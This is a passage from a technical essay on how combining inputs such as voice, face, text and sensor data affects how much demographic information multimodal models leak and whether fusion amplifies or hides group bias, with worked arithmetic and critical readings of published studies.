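so a probe can understate the leakage but can't overstate it. A weak probe may understate it badly. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) describes a consistent pattern in earlier work on voices: a linear probe is enough to recover gender, but age and accent often need a non-linear one. A study that used only linear probes might conclude that a representation hides age when it doesn't.

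The bound applies to a probe's expected performance, so a score from a small test can exceed the bound by chance. Khan and colleagues train four types of probe on each representation and report the strongest. This reduces the risk of missing information about the attribute, but choosing the strongest probe by its score on the test people would raise the result slightly.

### Why joined inputs contain at least as much

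For two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, the chain rule of information theory gives

$$I(A;\,X_1, X_2) = I(A;\,X_1) + I(A;\,X_2 \mid X_1).$$

The second term is what $X_2$ adds for someone who already has $X_1$. It can be zero but not negative, because anyone with both inputs can ignore $X_2$.

This guarantee covers the inputs, but a trained model may discard part of what they contain. Suppose a model predicts emotion from a voice and a transcript. If the words are enough for most predictions, the model may keep less of the voice than a model that has only the voice. The combined model's representation could then reveal less about sex than the voice model's. The guarantee does extend to representations if a developer trains two models separately, freezes them and places their representations side by side, because the result contains everything that either contained. It no longer holds if the developer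 trains the branches together, because each branch may learn a different representation from the one it would have learned alone. Late fusion can discard even more, since it may keep only an average of two numbers.

The probe must also learn more from the same number of people when the representation is longer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that an additional input does not always reduce uncertainty for an observer with limited data.

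In *Promoting cross-modal representations to improve multimodal foundation models for physiological signals*, Fang, Sandino and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch to tell from overnight sleep recordings whether a patient was under 55. Balanced accuracy was 0.641 with the EEG alone and 0.626 with the EEG, eye, muscle and heart (ECG) signals together. When they instead pretrained the networks on unlabelled recordings, froze them and added a linear probe, balanced accuracy was 0.719 with all four signals and 0.703 with the best single signal, the ECG. The test set had only 219 patients, and the drop from 0.641 to 0.626 is smaller than the variation between training runs of the combined model. Still, the result shows that a model can fail to benefit from additional inputs.

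### Redundant and complementary cues

A second input is redundant if it adds no information about the attribute once the first is known, so that $I(A;\,X_2 \mid X_1) = 0$, and complementary to the extent that it does add some. Two microphones recording the same voice are nearly redundant. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what the second input adds by training one probe on the first representation and another on both, then checking how much better the second probe predicts the attribute.

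Suppose a cue follows a bell curve within each sex, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. The best rule puts the cut-off halfway between them and is right $\Phi(0.5) = 69\%$ of the time, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative bell curve. Now add a second cue of the same quality whose variation within each sex is independent of the first. The sum of the two cues has averages two units apart, but its standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{2}$, because the random variations partly cancel. The groups are now $2/\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to

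$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right) = 76\%.$$

If the two cues have a correlation of $\rho$ within each sex, accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the combined accuracy is 72%. With $\rho = 1$, it falls back to 69%, the accuracy of one cue alone, because the second cue is a copy of the first. The gain also depends on how accurate the first cue is. If sex can be identified from voice with 95% accuracy, adding an independent cue with 69% accuracy raises the combined accuracy to only about 96%.

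Cues can also reveal an attribute together when none of them reveals it alone. For example, two measurements, one from each modality, might each be positive half the time in both sexes, but always have matching signs in women and opposite signs in men. The sign of their product would then identify sex exactly, but checking each modality separately would miss this. A linear probe on the joined data could not fully recover the pattern either, because no straight line separates the two groups.

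Data from smartwatches and phones contain both kinds of cue. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on behavioural data such as steps, walking speed and hourly heart rate from about 162,000 people. It compared this model with an existing model of the pulse signal a watch measures with light, and tested linear probes on people not in the training data.

| Representation | Age error, years | Sex, AUROC |
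|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3.67 | 0.999 |
| Pulse signal | 2.89 | 0.997 |
| Both | 2.46 | 0.999 |

The two inputs carry complementary information about age, and combining them gives 15% less error than the better one alone. Either input alone predicts sex nearly perfectly, so combining them adds almost nothing. The behavioural results somewhat overstate the model's ability to recover age and sex, because the software that computes some of the model's inputs uses both attributes.

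Combining inputs has more room to help when each one is a weaker cue. *SleepFM* (Thapa, He and colleagues, 2024) predicted gender from 30-second clips of sleep recordings and tested on 1,401 new people. The AUROC was 0.829 from the heart signal, 0.790 from breathing, 0.778 from a group of brain, eye and muscle signals, and 0.850 from all three together. (The paper describes the brain signals as the most distinctive, but the heart signal scores highest in its tables.) If the three were independent and followed bell curves, the combined figure would be about 0.93, so most of what they reveal about gender must overlap. Some of that overlap may come from the training method, which rewards the model for representing simultaneous clips of different signals similarly.

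The same study shows that the method of combining signals matters. A network trained directly on all three raw signals to predict gender reached only 0.690, worse than a simple probe on the representation of any single signal, even though the network was trained on about ten times as many labelled people as the probes.

### Voice and words in emotion recognition

In *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019) first measured whether combining inputs makes a demographic attribute easier to recover. They were concerned that if an app sent a server a representation of someone's speech instead of the recording, an eavesdropper could try to recover the speaker's gender from the representation.

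The researchers used two datasets with both audio and transcripts. IEMOCAP has 10,039 utterances from ten actors, five men and five women, performing scripted and improvised scenes in pairs. MuSE has 2,648 utterances from 28 people talking about emotional topics. The models classified each utterance as low, medium or high in either activation, which runs from calm to excited, or valence, which runs from negative to positive. They trained audio-only, words-only and combined versions. The combined version processed sound and words in separate branches and joined their representations before predicting, which is called intermediate fusion. The researchers tested every version on speakers who weren't in the training data.

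The first three columns of figures below give a gender classifier's balanced accuracy on each version's representation. They come from the paper's tables, because its text gives different numbers for MuSE. The last column gives the calculated accuracy that the audio and words would reach together if they were independent cues like those in the example above.

| Dataset and task | Audio | Words | Both | Expected if independent |
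|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MuSE, activation | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Jaiswal and Mower Provost conclude that leakage "compounds" in multimodal systems. In both datasets, however, the increase over the better single input is six points for valence and only one for activation. Much of this difference follows from the arithmetic of combining cues. For activation, the audio is a much stronger cue than the words, so the words add little, whereas for valence the two are about equally weak, so each has more to add.

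The task also affects how much gender information a representation keeps. On the same IEMOCAP recordings, the audio model leaked gender at 0.73 when trained to predict activation and at 0.62 when trained to predict valence. Excitement affects the pitch and loudness of speech, so predicting activation probably requires preserving more of the vocal features that also distinguish men from women.

A second test in the paper is closer to the standard method. It freezes the emotion model and trains a separate attacker network on other data to recover gender. For IEMOCAP activation, the attacker scored 0.70 with audio alone and with both inputs. For IEMOCAP valence, combining the inputs raised its score from 0.61 to 0.68. On MuSE, the score rose by two points for activation and four for valence.

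These differences are small and come from few speakers. With ten actors split into five folds, each IEMOCAP test includes only about two people, so one unusual voice could move the result by more than a point. The paper's significance tests compare the models with versions trained to hide gender, not the combined models with the single-input ones. The six-point rises are more believable because they appear in both datasets, but the one-point rises could easily be noise.

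Two features of the data also limit how far the figures apply elsewhere. The researchers rescaled the sound features separately for each speaker, which removes part of the average difference between male and female voices. This may help explain why audio reached only 0.73 here, when probes on modern speech models recover gender almost perfectly. About half of the IEMOCAP utterances also come from scripts. If several pairs performed the same scenes, a probe could learn which lines belong to the female role, and the words would seem to reveal more about gender than they do in ordinary conversation.

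### Touch and motion sensors

Khan and colleagues studied the same question in systems that recognise phone users by how they touch the screen. They used FETA, a dataset of 486 people, and two models, BehaveFormer and Type2Branch. Each model had one version that used only touch data and another that also used data from the phone's motion sensors.

Adding motion data improved authentication but also increased leakage. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept impostors as often as it wrongly rejects real users, fell from 15.4% to 12.2% for BehaveFormer and from 8.1% to 6.9% for Type2Branch. Probes' accuracy in identifying gender rose by 1.6 percentage points for BehaveFormer and 2.8 for Type2Branch, and their accuracy for age rose by 1.5 and 2.0 points, respectively.

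Probe accuracy rose with combined inputs in all four comparisons, but the increases are small and start from a low level. Khan and colleagues set chance at 50%, but the dataset lists 231 men and 185 women, so always answering "man" would be right 55.5% of the time. The gender probes reached only 62% to 65.5%. Another table in the paper lists the touch-only figure for Type2Branch as 61.3% instead of 62.7%. This 1.4-point discrepancy is nearly as large as some of the reported increases.

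The researchers then applied four methods that suppress demographic information in a finished representation. PASS is designed to make the attribute unpredictable while preserving the distances between representations. AED rebuilds the representation in a way designed to defeat a classifier that predicts the attribute. HSIC reduces the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute, and IVE removes the components most closely associated with the attribute. Each cell below gives the accuracy of gender prediction, followed by the authentication error, both in per cent.

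| Method | BehaveFormer, touch | BehaveFormer, touch and motion | Type2Branch, touch | Type2Branch, touch and motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 / 15.4 | 63.5 / 12.2 | 62.7 / 8.1 | 65.5 / 6.9 |
| PASS | 57.8 / 17.2 | 56.9 / 12.2 | 60.3 / 10.3 | 58.3 / 10.1 |
| AED | 50.0 / 16.2 | 53.4 / 13.0 | 65.2 / 11.6 | 59.3 / 11.0 |
| HSIC | 50.0 / 24.2 | 52.0 / 35.0 | 63.2 / 19.4 | 57.4 / 11.6 |
| IVE | 55.4 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 44.7 | 59.3 / 26.6 | 53.9 / 26.6 |

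Suppressing gender information can severely harm authentication. IVE raises the error of BehaveFormer with motion data to 44.7%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. Khan and colleagues conclude that suppression harms authentication more when motion data are included, because the movements that identify a user overlap with those that reveal gender. Their results support this for HSIC and IVE on BehaveFormer, but not as a general rule. PASS removed more gender information from BehaveFormer with motion data than without, with almost no loss in authentication accuracy. On Type2Branch, all four methods left less gender information in the version with motion sensors than in the touch-only version, and the authentication error was no higher.

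### Growing sets of inputs

In *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared one modality with three, using inputs that, unusually, describe films and short videos, not people. For about 6,000 users of a film-rating site, they took the posters, plot summaries and trailer soundtracks of the films each user had rated, converted them into representations with pretrained models and averaged these for each user. They did the same with the titles, video frames and sound of clips watched by about 6,000 users of a video service. They then trained probes on 80% of the users to predict gender in both datasets, and age and occupation in the film dataset, and tested them on the other 20%.

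Leakage increased with the number of items per user, even within a single modality, and with the variety of modalities when the number of items was held constant. The second result fits the information argument, because Chen and colleagues concatenated the outputs of frozen models, which discards nothing. The first result can complicate comparisons between models. If a combined model also receives longer recordings or more examples per person than the single-modality models, some of its extra leakage may come from the amount of data rather than the combination of modalities.

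In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic attributes could be recovered directly from the inputs, without a probe. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 progressively more information from the public profiles of 263 X users and asked it to guess each person's gender, race or ethnicity, and age group, choosing from six age groups.

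| Information given | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Plus self-description | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Plus one post | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Plus two more posts | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Plus profile photo | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The model can nearly always infer gender from a name alone, so adding the rest of the profile improves accuracy only slightly. Accuracy for age starts much lower and rises by 23 points. The model got all three attributes right for 23% of users from the name and for 49% from the full profile, so the gender results alone understate how much the added inputs help.

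The age figures in every row but the last are the most trustworthy, because the age labels came from users' posts about their own birthdays, which the researchers withheld from the model. They labelled race mainly from selfies, so the photo gave the model much the same evidence the annotators had used. They also left out people whose gender or race was unclear, which makes the task easier than it would be on a random sample. For the last row, the researchers switched to an older model, GPT-4o, to process the photos, so the final increase reflects a change of model as well as an extra input.

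## How can fusion amplify a bias, and how can it hide one?

A fused model usually has more information about a person's sex than a single-modality model, but the effect on its predictions depends on how the errors from each input combine. If two branches both score women slightly too high, the fused model can wrongly flag more women than either branch does alone. If the branches err in opposite directions, their errors can cancel, and the fused model can look fair until one input fails.

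### How the attribute travels through each design

Imagine a depression detector with a microphone and a camera. Suppose that people who rarely smile are more often depressed, and that this link is much stronger in women than in men. Let $v = 1$ if the voice is a woman's and 0 if it is a man's, and let $c = 1$ if the person rarely smiles and 0 otherwise.

In early fusion, both features enter the same network, which can learn a rule such as

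$$\hat{y} = \alpha v + \beta c + \gamma v c.$$

The last term is an interaction. With $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, seldom smiling adds 0.2 to a man's score and 0.8 to a woman's. The model gives more weight to the same facial cue when the voice reveals that the person is a woman.

Intermediate fusion allows the same rule, but only for what the branches have kept:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha z_v + \beta z_c + \gamma z_v z_c.$$

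If the voice branch has discarded everything related to sex, $z_v$ no longer separates men from women, so the interaction cannot use it to tell them apart.

Late fusion averages two finished predictions:

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_v(v) + p_c(c)\big].$$

If two people have the same voice but only one of them seldom smiles, their scores differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}[p_c(1) - p_c(0)]$, which doesn't depend on $v$. Smiling must therefore shift the score by the same amount for both sexes, however long the branches train. If men and women are equally common and smile equally often, the best compromise in this example is a score of 0.5 for everyone. Among people who seldom smile, that is too high for men and too low for women. A model can therefore also treat groups unequally because it can't learn an interaction.

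This argument applies only to averages and weighted sums. A developer could instead train a small network on the two predictions, and that network could multiply them. Even averaging rules out only interactions between modalities. A face also reveals sex, so the face branch can learn the interaction without the voice.

Some evidence suggests that real cues behave this way. *Automatic Nonverbal Behavior Indicators of Depression and PTSD* (Stratou, Scherer and colleagues, 2013) used 53 video interviews to detect the two conditions from emotional expression and movement. The classifiers did significantly better when they took gender into account. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an interaction can make a detector more accurate. The interaction becomes harmful when one group's labels are wrong, as when men under-report their symptoms.

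Joining the inputs doesn't guarantee that a model can learn interactions. As Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out, a linear model on joined features splits into a sum:

$$w^\top[x_1; x_2] + b = w_1^\top x_1 + (w_2^\top x_2 + b).$$

The linear model uses early fusion, but like an average, it cannot learn an interaction between the inputs. In a test on 5,000 artificial pairs of vectors, the label depended on whether the two vectors pointed in broadly the same direction. The linear model got 52.8% right, barely above guessing, and a neural network got 99.0%.

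They also devised a way to remove the interactions from a trained model. It runs the model on every possible pairing of inputs, including mismatched ones, and replaces each prediction with

$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k),$$

where $t$ is the text, $v$ is the image and $N$ is the number of examples. This is the closest possible sum of a text score and an image score. On questions about pictures, where the benchmark's designers had made sure that neither input was enough, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. On seven ordinary tasks with social media posts, removing the interactions often made little or no difference, even for models that could have learned them. Those models date from 2020, and newer ones may use interactions more. The method would also suit a fairness study: pair each person's voice with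 everyone else's face, and check whether the group gap survives.

### Two branches with the same offset

Averaging can amplify a bias without any interaction. Suppose a voice branch and a face branch each give healthy people a score with random noise of standard deviation 1. Healthy men average 0 in both branches and healthy women average 0.5. The developer sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 10% of healthy men, which puts it at 1.28 for a single branch. Either branch then flags

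$$1 - \Phi(1.28 - 0.5) = 21.7\%$$

of healthy women.

Now average the two scores. If the noise in the branches is independent, it partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. The women's offset doesn't cancel, because both branches share it. Measured against the reduced noise, it grows from 0.5 to $0.5/0.71 = 0.71$ standard deviations. After the developer resets the threshold to keep the men at 10%, the fused detector flags

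$$1 - \Phi(1.28 - 0.71) = 28.3\%$$

of healthy women. Neither branch has become more biased, but the false positive gap has grown from 11.7 to 18.3 percentage points.

Personnel psychologists have long known the same arithmetic from hiring tests. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, give the group difference for an equally weighted sum of two tests as

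$$d = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r}},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences on each test in standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between the tests. They report that many colleagues expect the combined difference to fall halfway between the two. With uncorrelated tests, that guess is far too low. A test with a difference of 1.0 and another with none combine to 0.71, not 0.5.

In the detector, adding a face branch can therefore widen the gap between women and men even if its offset is smaller than the voice branch's. If the voice offset is 0.5 and the face offset is 0.3, the voice branch alone flags 21.7% of healthy women and the face branch alone flags 16.3%, but their average flags 23.7%. With independent noise, adding the face branch narrows the gap only if its offset is below about 0.21. A face branch with no offset lowers the share to 17.7%, still well above the 10% for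 men.

These figures assume that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, that the branches have equal weights, and that the noise in one branch is independent of the noise in the other. The last assumption is the least realistic. Someone who is tired on the day of the interview may both sound and look depressed, which raises both scores. If the noise in the two branches has a correlation of 0.5, the average flags 24.1% of healthy women. With a correlation of 1, it flags 21.7%, the same as one branch. A negative correlation would make the amplification stronger.

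Adding branches increases the share of healthy women who are wrongly flagged. Four branches, each with an offset of 0.5 and independent noise, would together flag 38.9% of them. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of branches, the share could not exceed 28.3%, however many branches the developer added.

The threshold also affects the result. If the developer keeps it at 1.28 after averaging, the detector flags only 3.5% of healthy men and 13.5% of healthy women. The difference shrinks from 11.7 to 10 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.8, so whether fusion has amplified the bias depends on which measure the study reports.

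### When the offsets cancel

Suppose the voice branch adds 0.5 to women's scores and the face branch subtracts 0.5. Alone, the voice branch flags 21.7% of healthy women and the face branch flags 3.7%. Averaging the two scores cancels the offsets, so the combined model flags exactly 10% of healthy people of each sex. Someone who checks only the final output will find no gap in false positives.

The balance depends on both inputs being present. If the camera fails and the developer resets the threshold for men, the detector again flags 21.7% of healthy women. If nobody resets the threshold, more people exceed it because the single score is noisier, and the detector flags 18.2% of healthy men and 34.2% of healthy women. Missing inputs are common, especially in hospital records.

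Changing the weights has a similar effect. If the developer finds the voice more informative and gives it 70% of the weight, the share of healthy women flagged rises from 10% to 15.4%. An attempt to improve fairness can also raise the share. It reaches 17.7% if the developer removes the face branch's offset but leaves the voice branch alone.

### When one modality dominates training

Developers often train all the branches together, and then the model may learn one modality well and neglect another. The reason lies in how training works. For a model that adds the branches' scores and turns the sum into a probability $\hat{y}$, each step changes the weights $w_m$ of branch $m$ in proportion to

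$$(y - \hat{y})\,\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial w_m},$$

where $y$ is the true label and $f_m$ is the branch's score. All branches share the factor $y - \hat{y}$, the remaining error. Once the voice branch has explained most of the training labels, little error remains and the face branch almost stops learning.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen in a simplified network with two branches, on data where each modality is sometimes insufficient by itself. The paper calls this design late fusion, but it is intermediate fusion as defined earlier. Only the branches whose random starting weights happen to match their data better learn good representations, so two training runs on the same data could produce different group gaps if the branches have different offsets.

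They also trained product classifiers on images, text or both. The text-only model performed better than the combined one. Each branch of the combined model, when tested alone, did worse than a branch trained separately. The image branch's accuracy fell to zero for some product categories, such as "fabric", that an image-only model could sometimes recognise.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) offers another explanation for why models neglect some modalities. Some neurons in the fusion layers respond to features from several modalities, which entangles the inputs, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The paper's remedy includes training the neglected branch to imitate the one the model still uses. If that branch encodes sex, this training might spread the information to the neglected branch too.

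Dominance mainly prevents the other branch from diluting the dominant branch's group gap. For fusion to make the gap larger than the dominant branch's own, something else has to happen. For example, joint training might damage the representations more for women than for men, or women's diagnoses might depend more on the neglected input.

*MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that uneven learning and group bias reinforce each other, because different groups may benefit from different modalities. Its glaucoma results allow a partial check of this claim. They come from two kinds of eye image from 10,000 patients: flat images of the back of the eye (fundus images) and three-dimensional scans (OCT). Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the men's AUROC minus the women's.

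| Network | Fundus image | OCT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.781 / 0.011 | 0.804 / 0.039 | 0.819 / 0.030 |
| ResNet | 0.777 / 0.006 | 0.833 / 0.035 | 0.826 / 0.026 |
| VGG | 0.795 / 0.008 | 0.822 / 0.039 | 0.795 / 0.008 |
| ViT | 0.760 / 0.003 | 0.809 / 0.024 | 0.777 / 0.004 |

None of the four combined models amplified the gap. With VGG, the combined model matches the fundus model in both accuracy and gap, as if the OCT scan had little influence. ViT shows nearly the same pattern. In both cases, the less accurate fundus input seems to dominate, which reduces the gap but also lowers accuracy.

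Three methods that make the branches learn more evenly reached AUROCs of 0.839 to 0.845, with gaps between men and women of 0.033 to 0.038. MultiFair, which also tries to equalise the groups, reached 0.861 with a gap of 0.037. All four performed better for both sexes than the plain combined models did, but their gaps were larger. The methods may differ from the plain models in other ways, but these results give little support to the idea that balancing the modalities narrows the gap between men and women.

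### When the attribute is a shortcut to the label

The invented branches had offsets from the start. In a real system, an offset can arise because knowing a person's sex helps the model predict the label. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men in the training data are depressed, and each branch can recognise sex. For a person of sex $a$, a well-trained branch produces the log-odds

$$s_m = e_m + b_a,$$

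where $e_m$ is the evidence from that modality, such as a flat voice, and $b_a$ is the log-odds of depression for that sex before any other evidence. If the two modalities give independent evidence among people with the same sex and diagnosis, the correct combination is $e_1 + e_2 + b_a$. Averaging the branches gives

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_1 + e_2 + 2b_a).$$

Averaging the two branches' outputs counts the base rate twice relative to the evidence. Women's odds of depression in this dataset are 2.7 times men's, but the fused model effectively uses a ratio of 7.1. Each branch uses the base rate correctly, and the error arises only when the developer combines them. A jointly trained model can avoid this error by learning that both branches include the same base rate.

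Joint training can also amplify a bias when one input reveals a demographic attribute that another doesn't. For example, a model that has only a transcript may detect the symptoms but not the speaker's sex. Adding the voice makes sex easy to identify, and if sex predicts the label, the model can use it whenever the transcript is ambiguous. As an extreme case, suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have the label, and the model has no other useful evidence. The most accurate rule is to flag every woman and no man, which turns a 20-point difference in the data into a 100-point difference in the predictions.

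Models that recognise actions in photographs show a milder version of this. Wang and colleagues cite a dataset that showed women cooking twice as often as men. Models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Balancing men and women didn't remove the problem, as with the object photographs described earlier. A probe could still identify gender from the model's outputs with 74.8% accuracy.

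Amplification here means that a model exaggerates a pattern in its data, not that a fused model is worse than its branches. The suspected cause is features that aren't labeled in the data. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. It will then predict cooking too often for women, because women appear with children more often than men do. A second modality can add more such features, such as a child's voice in the background.

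### How good overall results hide a gap

Developers usually fuse inputs to improve accuracy, and the improvement can distract from a growing gap between groups. In the earlier example, two branches both score women 0.5 too high. Suppose half of each sex is depressed, and depression raises every score by 1.5.

| | One branch | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy men flagged | 10.0% | 10.0% |
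| Healthy women flagged | 21.7% | 28.3% |
| Depressed men flagged | 58.6% | 79.9% |
| Depressed women flagged | 76.4% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy for men | 74.3% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy for women | 77.3% | 82.8% |

Fusion raises accuracy for both sexes and narrows the difference between them from 3.0 to 2.2 points. It also narrows the gap in true positive rates from about 18 points to 14. Only the false positive rate shows that fusion has made the detector worse for healthy women. The accuracy figures don't reveal this because the detector wrongly flags more women but misses more depressed men, and these errors nearly balance.

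Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, found a similar pattern in a classifier that screens TikTok videos for content unsuitable for children. The classifier combines a representation of the video with a representation of the speech and on-screen text. They compared clips by language, which isn't a protected attribute in their study, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Language | Clips | Accuracy | Safe clips wrongly flagged | Harmful clips missed |
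|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 93.8% | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| English | 234 | 96.6% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Not identified | 74 | 97.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

Clips in no identified language have the highest accuracy but also the highest rate of safe clips wrongly flagged, at 2 of 12. None of the differences between groups is statistically significant. With a sample this small, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from English only if the true rate for the unidentified clips were around 45% to 50%.

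Subasi and Chudziak found clearer differences earlier in the pipeline. The system cuts off text after 64 word fragments, and Vietnamese needs more fragments than English for the same number of characters. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip. A probe could also recover the language group from the text representation far better than chance, but not from the video representation. The differences in the input may not have affected the final decisions, or the test may have been too small to reveal an effect.

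Replacing the video with a blank frame reduced the gap between the groups to exactly zero, because the classifier then flagged every clip. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 74.7%. This result doesn't show that the video had caused the gap, since any classifier that flags every clip has the same error rates for all groups and will pass any comparison of them.

Opposite errors can also cancel within one group. Suppose a fused detector scores older healthy women 0.5 too high and younger healthy women 0.5 too low. It flags 21.7% of the older women and 3.7% of the younger ones. If the two age groups are equally large, it flags 12.7% of healthy women overall, compared with 10% of healthy men. That difference is too small to notice in a typical study with a few dozen women, but the older women are nearly six times as likely as the younger ones to receive a false alarm.

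### When one branch replaces what another has lost

Removing sex from one branch's representation may not prevent bias in a multimodal model, because another branch can supply the same information. Suppose a developer removes the 0.5 offset from the voice branch but leaves the same offset in the face branch. The share of healthy women flagged by the average falls from 28.3% to 17.7%. If the developer then retrains the fusion layers on data in which sex helps predict the label, the model can gain accuracy by relying more on the face. As the weight moves to the face, the share rises towards 21.7%, although a probe on the voice branch would still find no information about sex.

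CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions. In its training data, a picture may show a woman while only the caption mentions her job, so checking the images and captions separately could miss a link between gender and occupation. To address this, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, identified both attributes in both images and captions and removed the correlations between them across all combinations of the two modalities.

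They note that even this can leave an indirect route. A model may associate pilots with men, even if the data don't link the two directly, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other pictures. They tried removing the links between gender and a list of such intermediaries, including "computer" and "briefcase". This made the models less likely to favour one gender in unrelated images, but it also made separating gender from occupation less effective, probably because the data couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

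### Do biases add up, cancel or follow one modality?

Drissi (2024), in *More is Less?*, examined how often each outcome occurs when a model combines images and text. Her categories come from MMBias, a collection of 3,500 images and 350 English phrases about religions, nationalities, disabilities and sexual orientations. Each category has a text score $S_t$, an image score $S_i$ and a combined score $S_m$, which measure how strongly the category is associated with pleasant or unpleasant ideas. She calls the result amplification if $S_m$ is above both other scores, mitigation if it is below both, and neutral if it lies between them.

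Among 18 categories, she counts 4 cases of amplification, 1 of mitigation and 13 neutral ones. The proportions in the abstract would instead correspond to 4, 2 and 12. The abstract also links neutral cases to higher text bias, but in the results section, image bias is higher in about 77% of them.

A larger problem is that the scores are simulated. The methods section describes measuring similarities between representations, but the introduction explains that Drissi drew the scores by controlled random sampling and computed the combined score as a weighted mix with added noise:

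$$S_m = w S_t + (1-w) S_i + \varepsilon.$$

If $w$ lies between 0 and 1, the mix without the noise $\varepsilon$ always falls between the two scores, so every case would be neutral. With equal weights, amplification occurs only when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{|S_t - S_i|}{2}.$$

The number of amplified cases therefore depends on how much noise the simulation adds. Under the formula, the closer the text and image scores are, the less noise it takes to push the combined score above both. This explains the abstract's finding that amplification occurs when the text and image biases are similar.

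The simulation can't test the mechanisms in the two-branch example either. It mixes the bias scores directly, which assumes the halfway guess that Sackett and colleagues warn against, and it leaves out the reduction in noise that makes a shared offset more damaging. All the scores it reports are positive, so biases in opposite directions can't cancel. No model learns anything, so neither an interaction nor a shortcut can develop.

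Drissi's three categories are convenient for describing results, but her percentages are weak evidence of how real systems behave, even those that combine images and text. She thinks sound and video might behave differently, and that early fusion might compound biases from the start. The glaucoma models are a better test. In those models, the gap with combined inputs fell between the two single-input gaps or roughly matched the smaller one.

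*FAIR_XAI* (2026) reports dilution in recorded depression interviews, where adding sound and video reduced the bias associated with the text. The size of the bias depended heavily on how the system combined the inputs and on whether the model answered directly or passed its representations to a separate classifier. On another set of recordings from a laboratory, one vision-and-language model was biased mainly by gender and another mainly by race.

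## Is early or late fusion fairer?

The comparisons so far don't show that either design is fairer in general. An experiment on synthetic CVs favours early fusion, and one on video diaries favours late fusion. But in the first, a model scores as accurate when it copies a bias that researchers put into the data, and in the second, the late-fusion model appears to flag about four in five people as depressed.

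### Synthetic CVs with a built-in penalty

Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, created FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 invented job applicants. Each has a gender, one of three ethnic groups, a photograph of a face from that group and 12 features, such as education, experience and knowledge of eight languages. A formula turns the features into a score:

$$T = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{12} \alpha_i x_i$$

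where $x_i$ are the features, $\alpha_i$ are weights chosen with advice from a recruitment expert and $\beta$ is a little random noise. The formula ignores gender and ethnicity, so the groups should score equally well. Peña and colleagues then made two biased sets of scores by penalising certain applicants, one by gender and one by ethnicity. FairCVdb therefore contains something that real hiring data lack, which is the score that each applicant would have received without the bias.

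They trained a small neural network in four ways on 19,200 of the profiles and tested it on the other 4,800. They measured the gap between men's and women's scores with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

| Scores used in training | Input added to the CV features | KL divergence between men and women |
|---|---|---|
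| Unbiased | Gender | Near 0 |
| Gender-biased | Gender | 0.452 |
| Gender-biased | None | Near 0 |
| Gender-biased | Face | 0.171 |

For two bell curves of equal spread, the KL divergence is $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. If the scores followed such curves, a divergence of 0.452 would mean a difference of 0.95 standard deviations, and 0.171 a difference of 0.58. If an employer then set a cutoff that 10% of men passed, about 1% of women would pass it at a divergence of 0.452 and 3% at 0.171.

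The face input produced a gap between men and women even though the network that converted each photograph into 20 numbers had been trained only to recognise individuals. The model that received neither gender nor face scored men and women alike, despite being trained on biased scores. It also had the largest error of the four models because it could not predict the penalty in those scores, so measuring accuracy against biased scores can make the fairest model look the least accurate.

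### Early and late fusion on the CVs

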